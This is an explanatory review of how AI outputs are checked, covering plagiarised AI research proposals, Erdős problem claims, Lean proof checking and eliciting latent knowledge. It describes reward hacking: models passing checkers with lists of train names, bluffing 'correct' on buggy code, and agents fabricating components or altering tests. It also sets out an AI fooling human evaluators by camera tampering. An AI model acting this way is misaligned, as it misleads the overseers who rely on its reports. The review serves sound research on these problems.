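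Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They contacted the suspected source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including the cases in which they couldn't reach the source authors raises the figure to 36%. They consulted source authors only about scores of 4 or 5, so the six claims that ended with a score of 2 or 3 must have been lowered by those authors. The source authors therefore upheld 12 of the 18 claims they ruled on. If they had upheld the same share of the six unconfirmed claims, the total would have been 16 documents, or 32%.

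Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 showcased examples (two of the four by Si and colleagues' agent and three of the ten by The AI Scientist). The other seven were among the 36 new proposals, a rate of 19%.

One of the showcased proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to measure how confident a language model is in its answers. Si and colleagues' reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, compared with 5.5 for the human proposal printed beside it. Lin, Trivedi and Sun confirmed that its method corresponds step by step to one they had published in 2023. The proposal uses "resonance graph" for what they called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of points in a network is connected.

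Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. The example does disguise old steps by renaming them, but a model asked for a novel idea might well do this even if its training never rewarded hiding them.

### A different question and more to read

Four of the proposals appeared in both studies with the same text. The evaluators were different people, and they also answered a different question and consulted different material.

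Si and colleagues asked reviewers to score each proposal for novelty, excitement, feasibility and likely effectiveness, and reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each one. Reviewers could judge novelty from memory, since an idea that resembles nothing they have read will seem new. One reviewer praised an idea as "one that I have not heard of before". In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to existing papers to show that a method wasn't new, but a reviewer who found nothing familiar had no particular reason to keep looking.

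Evaluators have to search to find out where an idea came from. If the search turns up a paper, they can compare it with the text they are judging, and anyone who doubts their verdict can repeat the comparison. In the terms of the equal-reward result, the second group had a larger reading, meaning more information on which to base its verdict.

Gupta and Pruthi's tests of automatic detectors suggest that finding the source of a copied paper is harder than recognising the copy when the source is provided. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Given each copy and its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, GPT-4o caught 68.5% and Claude 51.3%. From memory alone, GPT-4o caught 32.7% and Claude 1.3%. Every document in this test was a copy, so the results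 don't show how often the models would flag original work as copied. Neither Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, nor OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, caught any of the 36 copies it received.

The agent that wrote the proposals already included a check of this kind. It retrieved up to 100 papers, selected the ten most similar and had Claude compare each with the proposal. This removed only about 1% of proposals. If 19% of those that passed were copies, as in the sample of 36, the check caught roughly one copy in twenty. It did better on GPT-4o's copies, which is unsurprising because each of those came from a single paper.

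### How much the 24% can support

For 12 cases in 50, a standard 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%, assuming a random sample. Gupta and Pruthi recruited the experts through their own professional networks, and the experts chose which proposals to score, so they may have picked ones they recognised. Forty of the documents came from one agent running on a 2024 model, and a different model or field could give a very different rate.

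Experts who presume plagiarism may also see it in ordinary resemblance. Asking the source authors was a useful safeguard and led to six reduced scores, though authors may be quick to recognise their own work in other people's. Experts with limited time will also miss some sources, so Gupta and Pruthi consider their figure a likely lower bound. That is reasonable only if few of the confirmed cases are mistaken.

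The more serious gap is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Human researchers also reinvent old methods, and Si and colleagues' reviewers complained that some human proposals were small changes to existing techniques. If 24% of the AI proposals in the first study were copies that received average novelty scores but deserved a 1, correcting those scores would lower the AI average from 5.64 to 4.53, below the human average of 4.84. But if more than about 8% of the human proposals were also copies, correcting both sets of scores would leave the AI average higher.

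Without that comparison, the study can't show that models copy more than people do, but it can still show that expert reviewers gave good scores to copied work, because that finding requires only the documents and their sources.

A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 24 AI proposals and 19 human ones to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours carrying out each one. New reviewers then judged the resulting papers and code. The average novelty score of the AI proposals fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while that of the human proposals stayed at about 4.9. The remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

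The fall suggests that the first reviewers were too generous, though they may not have missed any copying. No one traced the sources of these projects, and disappointing experiments may have made the ideas seem less original. The AI proposals' effectiveness scores fell even further, from 6.00 to 4.13.

### Automatic judges of novelty

Developers often use language models instead of experts to judge novelty. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) had seven models rate ideas taken from conference submissions, using abstracts of related work. Human reviewers' scores had placed 15 of the 277 test ideas in the lowest category, "not novel", but no model put any of the 15 there. The models' written justifications nevertheless resembled the reviewers'. A developer who rewarded the justifications would therefore reward models that argue like experts but reach the wrong verdict. The strongest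 model in the study, GPT-5, is no longer current.

Newer judges are also unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) had six models pick the more novel of two ideas. One version of the instructions included a sentence saying that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Deleting that sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of pairs that included an AI-generated idea. Two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this result holds even if the researchers mislabelled some ideas. If GPT-5.4 supplied the reward, a seemingly trivial change in wording could affect which ideas training favoured.

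Giving judges related papers raised their accuracy by at most 16 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. One judge agreed with human reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after receiving papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing concepts. Another judgment began correctly, describing an idea as a combination of known components, but the judge reversed its verdict when the retrieved papers didn't contain that combination. A poor search can make an old idea look new because the judge treats the few papers it receives as the entire literature.

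More searching didn't solve this. A judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.89 with only five abstracts. These scores assume that highly rated human submissions are more novel than ideas a model wrote in a single attempt. To check this, a computer science professor spent about five hours on 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time.

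Programs have become better at the narrower task of finding sources. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition using 200 documents that language models had each blended from two to four papers. Teams had to find those source papers in a collection of 100,000. The best system searched for each sentence separately and placed 85% of the sources in its first ten results, compared with 58% for a simple word-matching method. Word matching did fairly well because technical terms often survive paraphrase.

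The organisers made the task easier than it would be in practice. They knew that every source was in the collection, and they selected documents that still contained recoverable traces. A short proposal that renames its main components gives a search much less to match. The organisers also made 543 documents without these controls, but couldn't be sure that every source had left a trace. They wondered whether some of these documents still counted as plagiarism.

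### The Erdős solutions that were already published

Novelty is easier to define in mathematics, where the question is usually whether anyone has proved the result before. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists many of the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

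In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, because GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

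In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the searches, explain that they gave GPT-5 each problem and told it to search for an existing solution despite the "open" label. It returned references, which were generally accurate. Sawhney told Scientific American that on his first attempt "it just told me there was a reference". Sellke's announcement had described the problems only as "listed as open". The false claim of originality came from Weil's description of the searches, not from GPT-5's answers.

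The searches were useful because the solutions were hard to find. Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations. A 1984 paper settled Problem 515 by proving a more general result in different terminology, without mentioning Erdős or his problem. The solution to Problem 1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. An evaluator checking whether a model's proof is new would face the same obstacles.

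*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also contains a case that is much closer to plagiarism. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it gave an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they found a matching construction. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the complete answer nearly three years earlier, including the same proof of the lower bound. They concluded that GPT-5 had reproduced Alon's proof without recognising where it came from. When they asked GPT-5 Pro afresh what it knew about the question, it named Alon's paper.

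Guruswami and Gopalan understood the proof but couldn't tell from it that it was old. If Alon had never written his paper, the same proof from GPT-5 would have been a new result, because novelty depends on what other people have already written. Whether GPT-5 copied the proof is a separate question, which depends on how the model arrived at it. Its false starts don't settle this, since they could have been failed attempts at recall or steps towards working the proof out.

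### Evidence that a result is new

Supposedly open problems repeatedly turned out to have been solved already. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and a friend had obtained from GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved on its own, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that Problem 397, also supposedly open, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of either problem because it checks only the logic.

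A public register gives some idea of how common this is. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the register lists at least 57 results that AI produced with little human help and for which nobody has found comparable earlier work. For at least 24 others, someone later found comparable work. About 30% of the results that at first seemed new therefore had some precedent, although comparable work may not be identical. The share could grow as people search further.

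A search that finds no precedent makes it more likely that a result is new. After the October episode, Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting failed AI searches on the problem site. Suppose 30% of apparently new proofs have a precedent, and a search finds 80% of the precedents that exist. Out of 100 proofs, 70 are new and six have a precedent that the search misses, so a failed search reduces the chance of a precedent from 30% to about 8%.

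A human search also found no earlier solution to Problem 728, which Barreto and his friend solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. The searcher was a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that an earlier solution might still exist. Tao considered the solution new as far as anyone knew, but noted that people had already proved similar results by similar methods.

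The evidence of originality is stronger for a famous problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and that the counterexample used ideas from a distant field that no one had successfully applied to it. Unlike Problem 333, which few people had studied closely, this problem had occupied specialists for decades, so they would almost certainly have noticed an earlier disproof.

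## Automatic checkers that accept answers reached the wrong way

Answers to many tasks are easier to grade than originality, because a program can check them without searching earlier work. But the program may check only part of what developers want, and a model can produce that part without doing the rest.

### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program. The checker runs the program and accepts it if it classifies every train correctly. Comparing the program's text with a stored answer wouldn't work, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

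In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model can answer "trains with a red car go east" or just "train0 goes east". The second answer explains nothing, but the checker accepts either one because both give the correct direction for each train.

To tell the two answers apart, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars but keep the colours. The trains become t1, which has a red car, and t2, which has a blue one. The rule still classifies only t1 as eastbound. The list mentions only train0, which no longer exists, so it classifies no train as eastbound and fails. An answer that passes with the old names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

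Renaming doesn't expose every kind of list. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its features, without names, and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after renaming because the features stay the same. Exposing it would require testing it on trains the model hadn't seen.

The researchers tested 14 models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The eight models they classed as not trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards never submitted a list that passed the checker. The other six did so 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. Nearly three quarters of these lists came from one small model, GPT-5-nano. On the 250 hardest puzzles, it found a genuine rule about 3% of the time and submitted a passing list 184 times. The full-sized GPT-5 submitted only four passing lists across all 1,000 puzzles.

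GPT-5-mini listed more when it had more time to reason:

| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved with a rule that survives renaming | Lists that passed the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 55% | 0 |
| Medium | about 68% | 32 |
| High | about 80% | 84 |

The model mostly used the extra reasoning to find rules, since it solved about 250 more puzzles. But the extra reasoning also changed what it did when it couldn't find a rule. At high effort, it wrote a passing list for about two fifths of the puzzles it didn't solve. A passing list gets the same reward as a rule, and it is no harder to write when the rule is more complicated.

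The difference between the two groups of models is weaker evidence about training than it seems. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, so the researchers had to presume which group those models belonged to. Two OLMo-3 models that were certainly trained with verifiable rewards produced no lists. Three of the eight models in the other group, all from the Ministral family, wrote valid logic programs only about half the time, which gave them fewer chances to pass by any method. A comparison within one family is more informative. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 but for longer, produced 13 lists.

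The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker. One run rewarded answers that worked with the original names, while the other rewarded answers that worked after renaming. They scored each run with both checkers, out of a maximum of 10. In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the score with the original names kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

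The first run shows that a checker of this kind can teach a model to produce lists. The second shows that renaming removed the reward for listing names, but not that every accepted answer was a general rule, because a list of features would have raised both scores equally.

Helff and colleagues call the lists reward hacking rather than a failure of understanding. Their results at low effort support this. GPT-5-mini left about 450 puzzles unsolved without getting a single list past the checker, so failing to find a rule doesn't by itself lead to listing. The model also solved all the easiest puzzles, so it evidently knew what kind of answer the task required. But a model that submits a list has probably not found the rule for that puzzle, and in that sense it doesn't understand the puzzle. Helff and colleagues also suggest that small models list more because they have a weaker grasp of the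 objective, which fits poorly with their conclusion.

Some lists were disguised as general rules. GPT-5, for example, once wrote a rule whose conditions named individual cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. But their checker accepted plain lists just as readily, so disguising a list earned no extra reward. GPT-5 may have been following the instruction to write a rule.

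All these results come from train puzzles, and the researchers leave open whether models take similar shortcuts in other kinds of reasoning.

### Answers that no checker can confirm

Renaming trains takes almost no effort, but no number of tests can prove that a program is free of bugs. *Honesty Is a Race* works out how this affects a model that reads programs and reports whether they are buggy.

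Suppose a model earns b for answering "correct", whether or not the program is correct. To answer "buggy", it must give a counterexample, and it earns r if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" always earns b, while an honest attempt at a counterexample earns pr on average.

The experiments used GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected average is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting that from b gives the expected score of a bluff:

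(n − k)/n × (b − pr).

The same subtraction gives an attempt k/n × (pr − b). Both fractions are positive whenever the group contains both kinds of answer, so the sign of pr − b decides which kind training favours. Honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1.

One of the models in the paper has a p of 0.77, so r has to be more than 1.30 times b. If b is 1 and r is 1.2, a working counterexample earns more than a bluff, but attempts to find one average only 0.92, so training favours bluffing. The paper calculates that with the division, this model's threshold would fall to r = b.

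Giving no reward for the answer "correct" would remove the reward for bluffing, but it would also remove any reward for recognising a program that works. A model could then call every program buggy without losing any reward.

The paper tested the threshold on two code models and on logic puzzles that stand in for code. In each puzzle, the model must decide whether one fact follows from others by given rules. A program can check proofs of either answer, but the experimenters deliberately gave a reward of b for "it follows" without a valid proof, so that this answer served as the equivalent of "correct". They also used school mathematics problems, where the safe answer was "I don't know". Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which the paper defines as giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases that call for it.

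In the mathematics problems, a right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. The starting model got 70% right when it answered, so by the same calculation, it should stop answering when λ exceeds about 2.34, the ratio of right to wrong answers (about 0.70/0.30). At four times that penalty, the trained model declined at least 99% of the problems, even those it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

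#### The pull of programs that are correct

The simple condition considers only buggy programs. Training also includes programs that really are correct, and on those "correct" is the right answer. Rewarding it there makes the model more likely to give the same answer elsewhere, because one network handles both kinds of program. The full condition for a training step to make the model more honest is therefore

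p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b).

W_t measures how undecided the model is about buggy programs, and W_o does the same for correct ones. If the model calls a program buggy with probability h, that program adds h(1 − h) to the total for its group. This is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same answer. On a correct program, a wrong answer gets c less reward than the right one. The coupling, s, compares how much training on correct programs changes the model's answers on buggy programs with how much training on other buggy programs changes them. The term p̃ is the success rate p with more weight on the programs the model is still undecided about.

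For code, c equals b. If s is 1 and the model is equally undecided about correct and buggy programs, κ is 1, and attempts have to earn twice as much as bluffs. Suppose the model learns to recognize correct programs 99% of the time but is still right about buggy ones only half the time. Each correct program then adds 0.0099 instead of 0.25, and with equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, κ falls to 0.04.

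The correction explains why some runs got worse before they got better. When pr/b was 1.25, one code model went from catching 66% of buggy programs to catching none after 30 steps. By step 100 it was back to 39% and still improving. The experimenters then trained the same model on buggy programs alone, which makes κ zero, and it caught 92% of them after ten steps. But because this training included no correct programs, by step 30 the model called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

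#### A checker and a lottery with the same starting pay

Below the threshold, a checker can still preserve honesty, which the paper shows by comparing it with a lottery. The lottery gives a reward of r at random, regardless of the counterexample, with probability equal to the model's original success rate. At the start, an attempt has the same expected reward under both schemes.

The difference appears as the model learns. The checker rewards only counterexamples that work, so training improves them and their success rate, p, rises. The lottery rewards good and bad ones equally, so the model has no incentive to improve them. In the logic puzzles, the model lists everything that does follow instead of giving a counterexample. The experimenters started four pairs of runs there with pr/b at 0.95. Under the checker, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. Meanwhile, p rose from 0.77 to about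 0.865, which raised pr/b to about 1.07, and after 160 steps the model was honest in 68 to 85% of cases. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less.

The paper calls this a race because bluffing makes attempts rarer, and a model can improve only at what it still attempts. If the attempts die out before pr/b passes 1, they don't come back. When pr/b started at 0.80, bluffing won every run. At 0.93, one of two checked runs recovered. For a harder set of puzzles starting at 0.92, the paper estimated beforehand that each checked run had a 4 to 13% chance of winning, and none of the three won.

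Making r too large can lead models to call correct programs buggy, because a strong push towards answering "buggy" on buggy programs carries over to correct ones. Based on measurements of the two code models before training, this effect should outweigh the opposing pull when pr/b exceeds about 2.2. With the ratio at 2, the models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, although they caught around 90% of the buggy ones. A developer who measured only the share of bugs caught would have judged the higher r a success.

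In the logic puzzles, starting with generous rewards and reducing them later worked better. On the harder set, a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. The experimenters then switched to rewards that would have given the original model a pr/b of 0.92. The improved model's pr/b was 1.07, and it stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. The original model, trained on those rewards from the start, ended between 20% and 47% honest.

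#### What a collapsed model still represents

The experimenters tested whether models that had collapsed into answering "it follows" every time had lost the ability to distinguish when something follows. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate the two kinds of puzzle in the starting model, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them in the right order 92 to 99% of the time.

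So the models still represented the difference, though their answers no longer reflected it. Training had also shifted the internal scores, and with the original cutoff the probe misclassified 55 to 98% of the puzzles where the fact did not follow. A developer could still have found the distinction by comparing scores across puzzles, but would have missed much of it by relying on that cutoff. The probe can't show whether the model uses this information, and the experimenters tried it only on the easier logic puzzles.

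These collapses differ from a pupil's memorised sums because the model had the information that made the honest answer right. Training taught it to give another answer by rewarding that answer more. In the train puzzles, by contrast, a model that listed trains had probably not found the rule. Researchers might be able to tell the two cases apart by looking inside the network.

The thresholds are unlikely to transfer exactly to large models. The paper's models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of its results come from a single run. Its training setup also rewarded every false "correct", whereas a real test suite catches some bugs. If tests caught 60% of them at random, the average reward for a bluff would be 0.4b, and with p at 0.77 the simple threshold for r would fall from 1.30b to about 0.52b. A model that learned which bugs the tests miss could still bluff on those.

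### Programs that pass their tests

A coding model typically receives a description of a bug and earns a reward if the repaired program passes a set of tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways to pass without doing the intended work. A model can write code that handles only the cases in the visible tests, or find the published fix and copy it. It can also alter the tests, which is tampering rather than imitation.

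Hidden tests can expose code that fits only the visible ones. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 30 systems programming tasks, with visible tests for separate features and hidden tests for how the features work together. The benchmark measures reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates. This measure is indirect, because an honest programmer can also write features that work alone but fail together. Reading the code is a better way to tell cheating from a mistake.

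In the same paper's experiments on agents that install software, some agents made up a replacement for a missing component so that the installation would pass its checks. Telling them not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it. Some agents broke a rule they had just quoted, so those agents, at least, had not missed the instruction. The samples were small.

Wrong programs can pass even well-known tests. Gupta and Joshi report a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults, in which an automated attacker tried to find repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks at the first attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. These figures measure how many tasks a deliberate attacker can cheat on, which is more than the share that models cheat on in practice. In another study in their review, 13 leading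 models exploited weaknesses in the graders of tool-using tasks at rates from 0 to 22.3%.

Accepting wrong programs doesn't always spoil training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with short programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong answers. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow over 800 steps. A likely reason is that each set of tests missed different mistakes, so the model had no single trick to learn, whereas listing trains works on every puzzle.

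Stricter tests can also reject correct answers. When language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct repair. Targeted fixes worked better. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests in the short programming problems removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code. In the tool-using tasks, strengthening the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of genuine success.

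### What a proof checker settles

Mathematical proof allows a much stronger check. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, tests every step against fixed rules of logic, so a proof that only looks right fails. Checking a proof can be quick even if finding it took years.

If a mathematician only wants to know whether one theorem is true, it doesn't matter how the proof was found. A proof that the proof assistant's kernel accepts is valid even if it was found by a lucky guess.

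AI systems used such proofs to settle well-known open problems in 2026. In August, according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model's solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years, all with complete Lean proofs. Two were Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people helped prepare the manuscript and formal proofs, but the mathematical arguments came from the model. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that OpenAI fully formalized these results in Lean.

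In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Volunteers confirmed that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels accepted it.

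Nobody can yet explain that proof from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who says he hasn't mastered large parts of it. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. The proof gives complete reasons why the theorem is true, but mathematicians also want an explanation they can use elsewhere, and the kernel doesn't test for that. A developer who wanted to train models to write illuminating proofs would need another reward.

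The software around the kernel can also let a false success through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success when the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and using several independent kernels, as the volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, guards against other bugs.

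#### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses the intended problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded. In a faithful version, the function's value at some point x in a non-empty compact set is at least as large as its value at every point y in the set.

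If the translator omits the condition that the set is nonempty, the statement becomes false, because an empty set has no points, and no prover can prove it. If the translator reverses the order of the quantifiers and says that every y has some x whose value is at least as large, the statement becomes trivial, because x can be y itself. A model could prove that version in one line and get full reward without showing anything about maximums.

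Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, which together hold about 10,000 problems. The same problem often appears in several versions, and many warnings may be harmless, so the warning count doesn't give an error rate. But in 398 cases the tools proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

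Some errors come from conventions that a mathematician may not expect. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and 2 divided by 0 is also 0. Other statements contain assumptions that contradict each other. An early version of one problem defined the smallest period of a sequence in a way that no sequence could satisfy. Contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion, so a prover could complete the proof by showing the contradiction, without solving the intended problem. When the researchers corrected the statements, some models' scores fell and others rose, because some of the faulty problems had been trivial and others impossible.

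Even when a statement is correct, Lean can accept a proof of it that was translated from a wrong written proof. Mathematicians and models often write a proof in ordinary language first, and a model then translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how an error in the written proof can go unnoticed. They asked a model to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the corrected proof without checking the written one.

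Experts judged that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean, had changed the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, a student's small slip kept the Lean statement from compiling, and the system revised its translation until it compiled, which removed the slip. Its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong, but the requirement that the code compile worked against this.

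OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has similar mismatches. In one place, the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and reaches its bound by a different sum. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written proof's individual lemmas need the same scrutiny as those in any other paper. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this is a worst-case result and doesn't prevent careful translation of a particular paper.

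The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because the final statement is short and people had written it before the proof existed. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how it entered Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Maier reports that two separate tools confirmed that the proof ends in exactly this statement, and that mathematicians read the definitions behind it by hand.

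Checking a translated statement by hand is practical for one famous theorem, but a training run may use thousands of model-translated statements. Gupta and Joshi describe one such system, in which a model turned proposed answers into Lean statements and then tried to prove them. About 15% of the answers the system accepted were wrong.

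## Human evaluators and answers that only look true

Human graders can be persuaded in ways that a proof checker can't. If graders tend to believe certain wrong answers, a system can earn full reward by learning what they will believe. The most troubling case is a system that has the right answer internally but gives the answer people expect instead.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this case with an AI that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and machinery for stopping thieves, much of it too complicated for people to operate. A network called the predictor uses the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos people would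 like.

The search may find a plan that protects the diamond, or one that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Both plans produce videos that look the same, so people rate the plans equally. Adding cameras would make tampering harder, but the AI would then search for plans that fool all of them, and Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on whether people can set up cameras that the AI can't fool.

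The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. In that sense it knows that the diamond is gone, even though it outputs a picture of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, a gap that also affects ascription universality. They rely on clear cases, in which a concrete fact about the world affects what the camera shows, and some feature of the network's computation tracks that fact and improves its predictions.

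Developers could then add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened, hoping that it would still answer truthfully in scenes people can't follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

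Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the first kind of variable into the second. It finds the points the diamond occupies, checks whether they lie inside the vault, and answers accordingly. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video from the predictor to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

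On the training scenes, a person watching always reaches the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They disagree only when a plan would fool people, which is when the answer matters. Any mistakes in the training labels would give the simulator a higher score than the translator. If people mislabelled 10 scenes out of 1,000, the translator would match 990 of the labels and the simulator would match all 1,000.

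A teacher can catch a pupil who has only memorised twenty sums by setting a twenty-first, because the teacher knows the answer. Human evaluators cannot use this test to tell whether a model gives true answers or answers that only look true. The questions that would reveal the difference are ones that people would answer wrongly, so nobody can label them correctly.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

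One way to get such labels is to have one person, the operator, run the vault and try to fool another, the observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. The observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator supplies the label, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the question wrong.

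But training could produce a reporter that simulates a far more careful observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would do as well as the translator on every scene a human operator could stage, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample to the idea that AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, even assuming the assistants are honest. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the same holds for the vault, the predictor could contain knowledge that people and their assistants couldn't acquire with similar compute.

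Other fixes leave the labels alone and try to make training more likely to produce the translator. A penalty on complexity could do this if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons. But the dictionary may keep growing as the predictor gets larger, while the model of a person stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler. For example, if the predictor represents the world as atoms, the dictionary has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond.

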